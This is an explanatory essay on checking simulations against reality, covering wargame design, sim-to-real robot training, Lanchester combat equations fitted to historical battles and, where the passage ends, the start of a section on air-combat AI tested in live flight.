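The first version of the wargame measured supply routes in a straight line, even across mountains that trucks could not cross. Other faults created artificial stalemates. Whenever Chretien saw something implausible, he traced it to a rule, corrected the rule and ran the campaigns again. Each correction tended to expose another problem. Some decisions that looked irrational were sensible responses to a shortage of supplies. He considers these discoveries more valuable than the final table of wins and losses.

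Repeating a game gives people more chances to notice a faulty rule, but doesn't correct the rule by itself. Suppose a fault produces an absurd result in one game out of 200. The chance that it appears at least once is about 1 per cent in two games, 11 per cent in 24 and 99 per cent in 1,000. Somebody still has to spot it among the 1,000 records. Chretien knew how supply works and could recognize impossible routes, but a small error in the enemy's willingness to retreat would be harder to see.

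James Moorhouse, the Australian wargamer who wrote Turn Zero, suggests using many quick AI runs to explore a problem and then a few human games on the branches that matter most. This would have helped the CSIS team, which could play only a tiny fraction of its combinations. It could also repeat the weakness of SCEPTER's coarse search, because the human players would never see a branch that the AI runs had wrongly ranked as unimportant. Moorhouse warns that AI models produce rulings that sound right but are not, and that they depend heavily on how someone frames the question. One way to check the selection would be to play a few human games on branches chosen at random.

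### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

The policy that turned OpenAI's Rubik's Cube never received the cube's weight or friction, but the CSIS players seem to have known at least some of their game's settings. In games where the JASSM-ER could not hit ships at sea, US teams aimed it at ports and air bases. A real commander might discover the missile's limits only after firing it. In the three-plan example, a staff that knew which assumption set was true could pick the best plan for it and would average 72.5 points, while a staff that had to commit to one of the original plans beforehand would average at most 60. The Chinese players may also have known the settings, so it is unclear which side benefited more. But the games show what skilled players can do in each scenario, not how one fixed plan would perform in all of them.

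The ranges are also less certain in wargames than in robotics. The designers of the Open Ant could measure friction directly. Wargame designers can measure some things, such as the parking space at an airfield, but they have to choose many ranges by judgement. Even weapons tests can mislead them. Cancian and colleagues recount that tests before the Vietnam War indicated that two American air-to-air missiles would hit 71 and 65 per cent of the time, but in combat they hit 9 and 15 per cent of the time. A designer who had varied the test results by 20 percentage points in either direction would still have missed the combat rates by at least 30 points. Designers cannot test political assumptions at all, such as whether Japan would allow the use of its bases.

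Repeated wargames can also vary every weapon while keeping the same theory of how the enemy decides. In the CSIS games, human players tried different ways of invading, but the decision to invade was fixed. In Chretien's game, the program made the decisions for both sides in all 1,000 campaigns. Different random numbers can change the outcome of an attack, but not the attacker's aim. Designers could write several kinds of opponent or have language models play them, but they would still need evidence that any of these opponents behaves like the real enemy.

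An enemy can also react to the plan. China might choose a blockade because Taiwan has prepared for an invasion, whereas a floor does not become slippery because a robot has trained on dry ground. If the enemy can bring about the conditions that suit it, averaging over assumption sets makes little sense. If it can choose between sets 1 and 4, for example, it will choose set 4 against plan A, so A is worth 15 points to the staff however well it does under the other sets. B is then the safest of the three original plans. Such an enemy is more like the trained adversaries in robotics than like random variation.

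Advocates of robust decision making have a good reply to the complaint about uncertain ranges. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Domain randomization depends on its ranges because the robot has to act on whatever it learned from them. A staff can use the same kind of variation to find a plan's weak points and discuss what to do about them. The Ragnarok scenario was useful here even though nobody knew its probability. It showed how heavily the defence of Taiwan depends on Japan, which gives the United States a reason to settle the question of bases before a war.

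Nor do planners have to agree on exact probabilities. Let p be the probability that either set 3 or set 4 is true, and suppose that the two are equally likely, as are sets 1 and 2. The expected scores of the original plans are

$$A = 92.5 - 65p, \qquad B = 59 - 8p, \qquad C = 73.5 - 31p$$

A has the highest expected score if p is below about 56 per cent, C if p is between 56 and 63 per cent, and B if it is higher. Two officers who put p at 20 and 50 per cent should therefore both choose A if they care only about the expected score. They would need to settle their disagreement only if one of them put p above about 56 per cent.

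This reply works only for weaknesses that the model can represent. Suppose the enemy's script is too passive in all four sets, which adds 15 points to A's score in each. A's true average is then 45, the lowest of the three, but the staff could not learn this from the table. A model can also contain weaknesses that do not exist in reality. If an ally's ports are too easy to close in the model, the staff may spend money on a second supply route they do not need.

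Repeated revision also brings back simulation optimization bias, because each change fits the plan more closely to the same futures. Running the finished plan in futures not used in the revisions, much as SPOTA uses fresh simulators, would expose some of this bias.

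## Legged robots corrected with measurements from real hardware

A wargame designer who doesn't know a missile's hit rate often has to guess a range of values, but a roboticist who is unsure how a motor will behave can usually run it and measure. System identification uses such measurements to correct the simulator, and real-world fine-tuning uses them to correct the policy.

### Fitting a simulator to recordings

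Suppose the box-pushing robot's simulator needs a friction value. Somebody shoves the real box so that it starts at 1 metre per second, and it slides 25 centimetres. A friction coefficient of about 0.20 gives the same distance in the simulator. When many settings are unknown, a program searches for the combination ξ that makes this sum smallest:

$$\sum_t \left\| s^{\text{real}}_{t+1} - f_{\xi}(s^{\text{real}}_t, a_t) \right\|^2$$

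Here s is the system's state (its positions and speeds), a is the command it received, and f_ξ is the simulator's prediction of the next state. The sum adds up the squared prediction errors over a whole recording.

The search produces a best value even if the model has the wrong form. With a friction of 0.20, the simulator predicts that the box will slide 1 metre when shoved at 2 metres per second. If the real box stops after 80 centimetres, matching that shove requires a value of about 0.25, so no single value fits both shoves. The simulator then has a structural error, perhaps a missing drag force that grows with speed, which nobody could have noticed from one shove.

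### ANYmal's motors

ANYmal is a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that the main difficulty in training it in simulation was its motors. The robot's stiff limbs turn on good bearings, so textbook equations describe them well. But each of the 12 joints has a spring between motor and limb, and a command passes through several layers of software and a built-in controller before the limb moves. These add delays that are very hard to calculate.

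Earlier researchers had described such a motor with nearly 100 parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues built their own model from the motor's real control code and spent more than a week tuning it. A policy trained with this model shook the robot's legs violently, and the robot fell before completing a step. The same happened with a policy trained on ideal motors that respond instantly.

They then replaced the motor equations with a small neural network.

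1. They moved the real robot's feet in waves, at 1 to 25 cycles per second, so that the feet kept touching and leaving the ground. Somebody also disturbed the robot by hand. Sensors recorded each joint's speed, its distance from the commanded position, and its torque (turning force).
2. They trained the network to predict the torque from the joint's position errors and speeds at three moments: now, a hundredth of a second ago and two hundredths ago. This short history lets the network allow for delays that no sensor measures directly.
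3. They put the network into the simulator in place of the motor equations.
4. They trained new policies in this simulator and loaded them onto the robot.

The recording took less than four minutes but produced more than a million samples, because the sensors took 400 readings a second from each of the 12 identical motors. The motors can produce up to 40 newton metres of torque. On recordings not used in training, the network's torque predictions were off by 0.74 newton metres on average, compared with 3.55 for the ideal motor model. On data from the trained walking policies, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74, respectively.

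The recorded movements had to cover a wide range of frequencies, because otherwise the network made the simulated robot oscillate unnaturally during training. A policy produces many different movements as it learns, and a model fitted to only a few of them can be badly wrong about the rest, like the networks in Singh's experiment whose recordings included no falls.

After measuring what mattered most, Hwangbo and colleagues used domain randomization to cover much of the remaining uncertainty. The masses of the robot's parts in their design drawings could be off by about 20 per cent, so they trained on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and centres of mass.

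The fastest policy ran at 1.5 metres per second on the real robot, ANYmal, and 1.58 in simulation. The robot's previous record was 1.2. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested, one of them nearly upside down. This policy worked on the first attempt on hardware, but it succeeded every time only after the researchers relaxed a limit on joint speed.

The failed policies are better evidence for the motor network than the speed record, because the researchers trained them by the same procedure as the successful ones and changed only the motor model. The speed record alone would be weak evidence, because the old record came from a different kind of controller.

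### Learned corrections to a simulator

The ANYmal team knew which part of the simulator to replace. When the error is harder to locate, roboticists can keep the simulator's equations and train a network to correct the result. This is a residual model, and its simplest form adds a correction g to the predicted next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + g(s_t, a_t)$$

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, correct the command instead:

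$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

Suppose the simulated motors are too strong, so the simulated robot can jump but the real one can't. The correction Δ then learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot can't jump either. The researchers freeze Δ and train the policy further in the corrected simulator, where it adapts to the weaker legs. They remove Δ before loading the policy onto the real robot, because its motors are already weak.

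Gao and colleagues compared the methods by using a second simulator, IsaacSim, in place of reality. They recorded a robot's movements there, replayed the same commands in the training simulator, and measured how far the body was from its recorded position. The table gives average errors in millimetres.

| Length of replay | No correction | Fitted parameters | Corrected next state | Corrected command |
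|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 19.5 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 seconds | 33.3 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 26.8 |
| 1 second | 80.8 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 37.9 |

No method helped much over a quarter of a second. Over a full second, small errors compound, and correcting the command removed more than half of the total error. Fitting the robot's mass, centre of mass and motor gains removed only 4 per cent, so most of the mismatch lay outside those parameters. Correcting the next state helped a little in long replays, but policies retrained that way succeeded in only 67 per cent of the hardest motions, while policies retrained with corrected commands succeeded in all of them.

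The real robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall that had to imitate athletic movements from videos of people. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings. The movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke while the researchers were collecting data. They settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose linkage is hard to simulate.

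After retraining, the average position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a basketball player's celebration. The celebration is more informative because it was not among the recorded movements, so the correction had not memorized it. But the comparison on real hardware covered only these two movements and did not include a simulator with fitted parameters.

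*QuadVerse* (2026) reports a similar gain on a four-legged robot. A policy retrained with a learned correction in the simulator followed its path more accurately in all five real walking tasks, with ten trials per task. The improvement was clearest in turns, where motor errors add up to a wrong heading.

Even with corrected commands, the simulated robot can move only in ways that the simulator's motors and physics allow. If the simulator lacks wind, for example, changing an ankle command may not reproduce the effect of a gust against the chest.

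### Practice on the real robot

Engineers can fine-tune a policy on a real robot without knowing what is wrong with the simulator. The robot practises, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy according to the rewards it receives. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from this in *SimLauncher*, using a robot arm that had to pick up a banana and put it on a scale. A policy trained in a simulated copy of the workspace succeeded 73.3 per cent of the time on the real arm. They then used that policy as the starting point for practice on the real arm. After each attempt, a person put the banana back and gave a reward if the arm had succeeded.

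Wu and colleagues ran the training three times. After an average of 37.5 minutes, the resulting policy succeeded in all 20 test trials in every run. Two other tasks also reached 100 per cent success: putting toast into a toaster after 42 minutes, and lifting a can with a many-fingered hand after 20 minutes. At those times, the best comparison method, which started from 20 human demonstrations instead of a simulator, succeeded in 53 to 82 per cent of trials.

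The perfect scores may slightly overstate the true success rates, because Wu and colleagues report the earliest version that reached 100 per cent. A policy with a true success rate of 95 per cent would pass 20 trials in a row about 36 per cent of the time. Even so, a rise from 73 per cent to somewhere near 100 is large.

The simulator remained useful during practice. A quarter of the training data came from successful simulated attempts, a quarter from successful real ones and half from the current practice. Leaving out the separate set of real successes hurt learning more than leaving out the simulated ones.

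Further training on the real robot can also undo what a policy learned in simulation. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The training algorithm keeps estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Estimates learned in the simulator will be too high for some actions on the real robot, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards those actions. They lead the robot into unfamiliar situations, where the estimates are even worse. Simulation optimization bias has the same cause, because optimization favours errors that make an option look better than it is.

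Their remedy is to correct the estimates 20 times for every change to the policy, and to make each change small. They tested it in more than 100 real training runs on an arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car. On all three, training failed to improve the policy when it changed after every correction, but succeeded with the slower schedule. The arm learned to grasp a cube almost perfectly in about ten minutes.

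A more cautious method is to freeze the original network and train a small added one. Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) did this in *SHOES*, using a four-legged robot that wore human shoes but whose policy had been trained without them. At first, the added network left the robot's behaviour unchanged. Ten minutes of practice raised the robot's backward speed in shoes from 0.10 to 0.25 metres per second, while the commanded speed was 0.30. The original policy had reached only 0.15 without shoes, so practice seems to have also removed part of the shortfall that existed before the shoes were added.

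Training in simulation first can also help a robot learn more from scarce real data. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm had to handle a chess king after training on 128 real demonstrations. A policy trained first in simulation succeeded in 18 of 25 trials, while one without that training succeeded in two.

### Using the simulator only to explore

Fine-tuning can fail if the simulator-trained policy never comes close to success, because the robot then collects no useful experience. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead train exploratory policies in the simulator, run them on the real robot, and learn the final policy from the data collected there.

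The known guarantee for direct transfer shows why an alternative is useful. Let H be the number of steps in an attempt, with at most one point of reward per step. Let ε be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the simulated and real probabilities of what happens next. The best policy in the simulator then falls short of the best real policy by at most

$$2H^2\varepsilon$$

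With 100 steps and an ε of only 0.001, that is 20 points out of a possible 100. Adding random actions on the real robot may not help. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some cases the number of real attempts needed to do better grows exponentially with the number of steps.

In a simplified version of their example, a robot passes 19 junctions and can turn left or right at each. Turning right leads to a small reward. Turning left every time leads to a door that is locked in the simulator but open in reality, with a large reward behind it. The policy that scores best in the simulator turns right. A robot that chose at random would reach the door about once in 524,288 attempts. But a policy trained in the simulator to visit every place would go straight to the door, because the simulator models the junctions correctly. One real visit would then show that the door is open.

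Exploring a task also takes less precision than completing it. In the real experiment, an arm had to push a puck from the centre of a table to its edge. A slightly wrong friction value in the simulator can make the arm miss the edge, but pushing the puck in any direction still produces data on how it slides. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 15 exploration policies in simulation, rewarding each both for doing the task and for behaving recognizably differently from the others.

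The method solved the task in all six real runs. Direct transfer followed by fine-tuning never solved it, even though the simulator had varied the table's friction.

The simulator still has to be good enough to bring the robot to informative situations. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that their method works if ε is below a certain limit, but they leave open whether ε has to be that small. In the locked-door example, ε is above the limit and exploration still succeeds. If the final policy has to be better, the limit stays the same, whereas direct transfer needs a more accurate simulator. Their bound on the number of real attempts contains H^16, so it isn't a practical estimate. Simulator errors can waste some of the exploration, but they can't inflate the final policy's score, because that score is measured on the real robot.

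### What the corrections depend on

All these methods need a real system that people can measure and that does not change its behaviour because somebody has modelled it. They also need repeatable trials, tolerable failures and quick feedback.

Measurement can be difficult even on a robot. Hwangbo and colleagues needed torque readings, and Gao and colleagues point out that many widely used robots do not provide them. Aljalbout and colleagues add that some physical properties are hard to measure precisely and change over time. Weight is easier to measure, and the designers of the Open Ant could use a kitchen scale for their robot.

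Robotics researchers can separate a policy's effect from luck by repeating trials. Gao and colleagues ran each of their recorded tasks 30 times, and Wu and colleagues could return the banana to the table after each attempt. Analysts can fit a combat model to records of a past battle, but they cannot rerun that battle with a different plan.

The consequences of failure limit what a robot can practise. Dropping a banana does no harm, and a laboratory can replace two broken humanoids. Frequent falls are a greater obstacle. Tsuruhara and colleagues say their method is not yet practical with footwear that often makes the robot fall, because a person has to set it upright each time. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes one solution, in which a robot arm supports a humanoid while it learns to walk on a treadmill. Chen and colleagues' theorem about domain randomization required mistakes to be reversible,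 and a similar condition applies to practice on hardware.

Feedback has to come soon enough to guide the next attempt. The robot in shoes received a reward 50 times a second. In *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026), a humanoid improved with only minutes of real data, but the computing between attempts made the sessions last several hours, with frequent battery changes. The 20 trials that tested the banana policy would take 20 years if each result took a year to arrive.

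Machines always meet the last condition, so it is easy to overlook. ANYmal's policies kept working for more than three months, even though the researchers changed the robot's equipment and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff. Motors wear out, but not in response to a simulator's predictions. A human opponent who learns how a staff has modelled him can act differently, and more recordings of his earlier behaviour would not correct the model.

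## Combat models fitted to past battles

Military analysts have fitted equations to past battles since the First World War. This is system identification with casualty records in place of robot measurements. If the equations fitted well, a plan's score in the model would be evidence of how the plan would do in real combat. Most attempts use one family of equations, which many computer models of war still use to calculate casualties.

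### Lanchester's linear and square laws

F. W. Lanchester, a British engineer, wanted to show why a modern army gains from concentrating its forces. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting. In his square law, they fall at the rates

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -aR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bB$$

The coefficient a is the number of Blue soldiers that one Red soldier puts out of action per day, and b is the reverse. The law is meant for aimed fire, where many soldiers can shoot at the same target and twice as many shooters cause twice the losses. The linear law is

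$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -aRB, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bBR$$

Lanchester's linear law describes unaimed fire into an area, where a shell does more harm if the area holds more people. Lanchester also applied the law to ancient battles, which he imagined as a series of duels.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves a relation between the two sides' losses. With starting strengths B₀ and R₀, the linear law gives

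$$B_0 - B = \frac{a}{b}\,(R_0 - R)$$

and the square law gives

$$B_0^2 - B^2 = \frac{a}{b}\,(R_0^2 - R^2)$$

### One battle that fits both laws

Records of older battles usually give only each side's strength at the start and end. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) points out that a single battle recorded this way supports both laws equally. Suppose Blue falls from 100 soldiers to 80 while Red falls from 100 to 60. The linear law fits exactly if a/b is 20/40, or 0.5, and the square law if a/b is 3,600/6,400, or 0.5625. A staff then uses each fitted law to judge whether 100 Blue soldiers should fight 150 Red ones to the end.

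| Question | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| Blue 100 against Red 150 | Blue wins with 25 left | Red wins with about 69 left |
| The same, but Red arrives in two groups of 75 | Blue wins with 25 left | Blue wins with about 61 left |
| Largest Red force that Blue can match | 200 | 133 |

So the same record supports opposite advice. Splitting the enemy also turns a defeat into a comfortable victory under the square law but achieves nothing under the linear law. A program that used the square law to search for good plans would therefore favor those that divide Red, and its scores would be badly wrong if the linear law were true.

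A count taken halfway through the battle would hardly help distinguish the two laws. When Red is down to 80 soldiers, Blue has 90 under the linear law and 89.3 under the square law. The timing of losses is more useful, because Red's losses per day fall by a fifth from the start to the end of this battle under the square law and by about half under the linear law. Analysts therefore need either daily figures or data from battles with very different force ratios. If they compare different battles, they have to assume that terrain, training and all other conditions were the same.

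### Iwo Jima

In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, Engel (1954) fitted the square law to the battle of Iwo Jima, with daily casualty figures for only the US side. US forces invaded the Japanese-held island in February 1945 with 54,000 troops and added 19,000 more within a week. For the Japanese, Engel knew only that about 21,500 troops were there at the start and almost none were left after 36 days.

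1. He divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily US strengths, which gave a b of 0.0106.
2. He used b to calculate how many Japanese soldiers were left on each day.
3. He divided the US losses by the sum of those calculated strengths, which gave an a of 0.0544.
4. He used both values to calculate the US strength for each day and compared it with the records.

By this estimate, a Japanese soldier put about five times as many opponents out of action per day as an American did. Engel judged by eye that the fit was good. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data*, measured it with R², a statistic that is 1 for a perfect match. Engel's version of the square law reached 0.994. The best linear law reached 0.903. A third candidate, the logarithmic law, reached 0.941. It makes a side's losses depend only on its own strength:

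$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -aB, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -bR$$

These values look more impressive than they are, because Stymfal compared troop strengths rather than daily losses. Strength changes slowly, apart from the jumps when reinforcements land, and every model has those jumps built in. A rule that assumes the Americans lost 580 men every day, whatever the enemy's numbers, would give an R² of about 0.91 in the same comparison, slightly better than the linear law. The square law beats that rule, but when Engel's calculated losses are compared with the actual losses day by day, R² drops from 0.99 to about 0.68.

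Stymfal also tried thousands of laws between and beyond the standard ones, and many of them exceeded 0.99. He attributes this to the missing Japanese figures. A model has to match the Japanese strength only on the first and last days, so its figures for the days in between can follow almost any path. He adds that Iwo Jima was an extremely unusual battle, in which the sides fought to the death, never switched between attacking and defending, and made no decisive manoeuvre.

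### The Ardennes and Kursk

Better data became available in 1989, when the US Army obtained a database of the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. A database of the Battle of Kursk followed in 1996, covering 15 days of fighting between German and Soviet forces in July 1943. Each database records daily strengths and losses for both sides.

Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, fitted a general law that includes the others as special cases:

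$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -a\,R^{p}B^{q}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -b\,B^{p}R^{q}$$

This is the linear law when p and q both equal 1, the square law when p = 1 and q = 0, and the logarithmic law when p = 0 and q = 1. Three studies of the Ardennes campaign arrived at three different laws. Bracken used ten days of the campaign, combined all forces into one number by counting a tank as 20 soldiers and an artillery piece as 40, and found that the linear law fitted. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign and added air sorties. He found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted, and that losses seemed to depend on a side's own strength. Hung, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2005), in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, later argued for an extended square law.

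Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that many different laws fit these battles about equally well, so a small change in the method or the data can change which one fits best. None fits well. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, reports one fit with an R² of only 0.11 and an exponent p of about 5.7, which would mean that doubling the enemy's strength multiplies a side's losses by more than 50.

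The next table gives R² for each law. The Ardennes and Kursk values are for daily losses, so they are not comparable with Stymfal's 0.99. A value of 0 means the law predicts daily losses no better than their average does.

| Data | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, weighted strengths | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, all combat units | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
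| Kursk, only units fighting that day | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, fighting units, in four phases | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

Counting only the units that were fighting improved the fit a great deal. At Kursk, the Soviets had far more soldiers overall, but on most days the Germans had more soldiers fighting. Changing the equipment weights made much less difference. Dinges got his best fit, an R² of 0.62, by counting a tank as one soldier. Using Bracken's weight of 20 lowered the R² only to 0.55. The data therefore give little basis for choosing between the two weights, although the choice would lead to very different advice on whether to buy tanks.

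*The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk* (Lucas and Dinges, 2004) is the source of the table's last row. It divides the battle into the German attack on prepared defences, the attack on hasty defences, the defence against the Soviet counterattack and the withdrawal, and estimates new coefficients for each phase. All three laws then fitted the data well, but as Pincombe and colleagues note, so did a rule that used the average losses of each phase and ignored the strengths of both armies. Part of the improvement is automatic, because four sets of coefficients were fitted to only 14 usable days.

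Dinges's daily figures show why new coefficients were needed. On 5 July, when the Germans attacked minefields and prepared positions, they lost about 69 soldiers for every 1,000 Soviet soldiers in the fighting. On 12 July, when the Soviets counterattacked near Prokhorovka, the Germans lost about 10 per 1,000. An analyst who had fitted the square law to the first day would have overestimated German losses a week later almost sevenfold. Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, similarly found that no square law with constant coefficients fitted the Inchon-Seoul campaign of 1950 in Korea.

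The shifting coefficients at Kursk point to a structural error in the model, as the changing friction value did for the sliding box. The equations leave out whatever made the prepared defences so deadly, so the coefficients have to change to make up for it. An analyst can adjust the coefficients after the battle, but a planner does not know in advance on which day the attack will stall.

### The "base of sand"

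If the equations for casualties are so weakly supported, larger models built on them are in doubt too. Davis and Blumenthal (1991) made this argument about US combat models in general, including wargames, in *The Base of Sand Problem*. Davis worked at RAND and Blumenthal advised the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and both had built such models. They called the Defense Department's approach "fatally flawed" because the department spent heavily on faster computers and networks but little on finding out whether the models were right. Organizations sometimes accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one more quickly.

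Some of their examples show officers learning the wrong lessons from wargames. Large exercises used maps divided into hexagons, each with one average terrain value, and officers wrongly concluded that they could not get through regions that were in fact passable. The simulated commander at the Army Research Laboratory made the opposite error. Officers also learned that an attack needs a big advantage in numbers, because the models understated the effects of surprise, speed and flank attacks. In November 1990, when the United States was considering a ground offensive against Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most of the models analysts were using could represent US forces almost only on the defensive.

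The models also disagreed with each other. In 1989, NATO wanted to know the smallest force that could still hold its line in central Europe. Analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the presenters did not at first mention any uncertainty.

The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes the analyst Stockfisch, who made the same complaint in 1975 and called for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work. The institute, which compiles data on past battles, repeated the criticism, and three US Army analysts published a partial rebuttal in 2018. The institute has an interest in the dispute because it has its own combat model. In *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019), it acknowledges an exception, describing the Army's test of its CEM model against the Ardennes data as one of the few real validations by anyone outside the institute.

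Davis and Blumenthal supply part of a serious defence of combat models. In past battles, the raw ratio of forces bore no relation to who won. Once a model allows for terrain, preparation and training, the results make sense, and the ratio of effective forces matters. So models can organize evidence that would otherwise look random. But some of the necessary values may be unknown before a battle, so the models describe past battles better than they predict future ones. Davis and Blumenthal also thought that the word "validation" implied too much certainty. They wanted each office to judge whether a model suited its study, and to use models to explore possibilities and communicate knowledge, much as Lempert later recommended.

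Lucas and Turkes write that, with the right coefficients, all three basic laws give about the same result, so it does not matter which one an analyst uses. This is true for reproducing the battle that supplied the coefficients. But planners want advice about new battles, and the example of 100 against 150 shows that the choice of law matters when the numbers change.

A law that holds for the parts of a battle may not hold for the whole, so testing the parts of a model separately, for example by measuring hit rates on a firing range, may not be enough. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat*, assumed that the square law was exactly right in each sector of a front and asked whether it also held for the whole front. Whether it did depended on how long information, decisions and movement took compared with the battle. One reason is that soldiers who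 have destroyed the enemy in their own sector have nobody left to shoot at until they move to another, but the square law for the whole front would still include their fire.

### Data from the war in Ukraine

More recent wars could provide measurements of modern weapons. The war in Ukraine has left an enormous public record of video, satellite images and maps. But repeating the Kursk studies would require daily strengths and losses from both armies, and in the first years of the war neither government published these for its own troops. Ukraine's General Staff issued its own daily estimates of Russian losses. An analyst using these would face the same difficulty as Stymfal at Iwo Jima, because many laws can fit one side's losses when the other side's strength is unknown.

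Public counts also rarely show which units fought on a given day, and at Kursk this information mattered more than the choice of law. The builders of the Kursk database could find it because, half a century after the battle, they had access to military archives in both Germany and Russia. Staffs with secret records can get better data on their own units, but they have to estimate which enemy units fought.

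Combat data also goes out of date. Small attack drones caused few casualties in Ukraine in early 2022 and a large share of them by 2025. A coefficient fitted to the whole period would average over two different kinds of fighting, and one fitted only to the latest months would be based on less data.

### When a plan relies on the fitted relation

A relation that holds in historical records can fail when someone acts on it. Pincombe and colleagues found that at Kursk the ratio of Soviet to German losses rose with the ratio of Soviet to German strength, with a correlation of 0.70. The logarithmic law predicts this pattern because it makes each side's losses depend on its own strength and not on the enemy's. A planning program that took the law literally would reach the absurd conclusion that Blue should send a single soldier, who would wear Red down as fast as an army would while Blue risked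 almost nothing.

Commanders' planning may have produced part of the pattern. They send more troops where they expect heavier fighting, so large forces and heavy losses occur together even if force size does not cause the losses. Pincombe and colleagues agree that commanders do this but doubt that it accounts for the logarithmic pattern. To the extent that it does, the pattern would vanish once a program chose force sizes by some other rule.

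The weight of ammunition fired may predict losses better than the number of soldiers firing it. When Pincombe and colleagues multiplied the weight of small-arms ammunition that the Germans fired each day by the number of Soviet soldiers, the product had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. That supports the idea behind the linear law. But the law's equation uses the number of German soldiers, which on most days was unrelated to the amount of ammunition they fired. The Germans decided each day how much to fire, and the law doesn't account for those decisions.

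The enemy's decisions can change in response to the plan, too. If Blue's plan depends on catching Red in two groups of 75, Red has a reason to keep its force together. In several earlier Pacific battles, Japanese troops lost many men in massed charges. On Iwo Jima they stayed in caves and bunkers, and Stymfal notes that counterattacks played little part in their plan. Coefficients from the earlier battles would have made the island look easier to take. Davis and Blumenthal expected modern armies to change in a similar way, because more lethal weapons would force them to spread out except at critical moments.

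Political decisions also provide far fewer cases to fit. The Kursk data include 14 usable days of losses for each side, whereas a government rarely has to decide whether to enter a war or open its bases to an ally. If a government gave way in four of five comparable crises, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability of giving way would run from about 28 to more than 99 per cent. If it gave way in 80 of 100, the interval would run from about 71 to 87 per cent, but no government has faced that many comparable crises. Even the five are unlikely to be independent, because leaders study earlier crises and try to avoid repeating them.

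### Ruling out models and setting ranges

A staff can still use records to reject a model without knowing the correct law. At Kursk, the square law applied to total numbers predicts that the ratio of Soviet to German losses falls as Soviet strength rises relative to German strength. The ratio rose instead, so no choice of coefficients can make that version fit that battle. Davis and Blumenthal also mention detailed models that predicted casualty rates far higher than any in history.

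Records of past battles can also supply better ranges than guesswork for quantities such as daily losses. From 5 to 18 July 1943, the German units fighting at Kursk lost between 0.3 and 2.4 per cent of their soldiers per day, and the Soviet units between 1.2 and 9.8 per cent. If a simulated army of similar size loses 30 per cent in a day, its designers should have to explain why. The range from one battle is too narrow, especially for new weapons, but adding more battles would widen it with real cases.

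Staffs can then test their plans across these ranges and under every law that the records have not ruled out. In the example of the two laws, Blue's 100 soldiers can beat up to 200 opponents under one law and up to 133 under the other. A staff that cannot tell which law is right can advise fighting 120 opponents more confidently than 150, because Blue beats 120 under both laws but 150 under only one.

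## Air-combat AI taken from simulation to live flight

The US Air Force can repeat a mock dogfight the next morning, whereas nobody can refight a battle such as Kursk with a different plan. Since 2020, the Air Force and DARPA have moved air-combat software from a simulator into a real fighter jet. The software, which its developers call an agent, consists of one or more policies that work the stick, rudder and throttle many times a second. Successive tests replaced different simulated parts with real ones.

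| Test | Aircraft | Opponent | Source of the opponent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Human pilot in a simulator | Exact simulator data |
| First live flights, December 2022 | X-62A, a modified F-16 | Simulated aircraft | Simulator data |
| Mock dogfight, September 2023 | X-62A | Crewed F-16 | Data link from the F-16 |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | X-62A | Simulated missile | Simulator data |
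| Have Heat, April 2026 | X-62A | T-38 jet trainer | Infrared sensor on the X-62A |

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Eight teams entered agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The winner, built by the small company Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger and won 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

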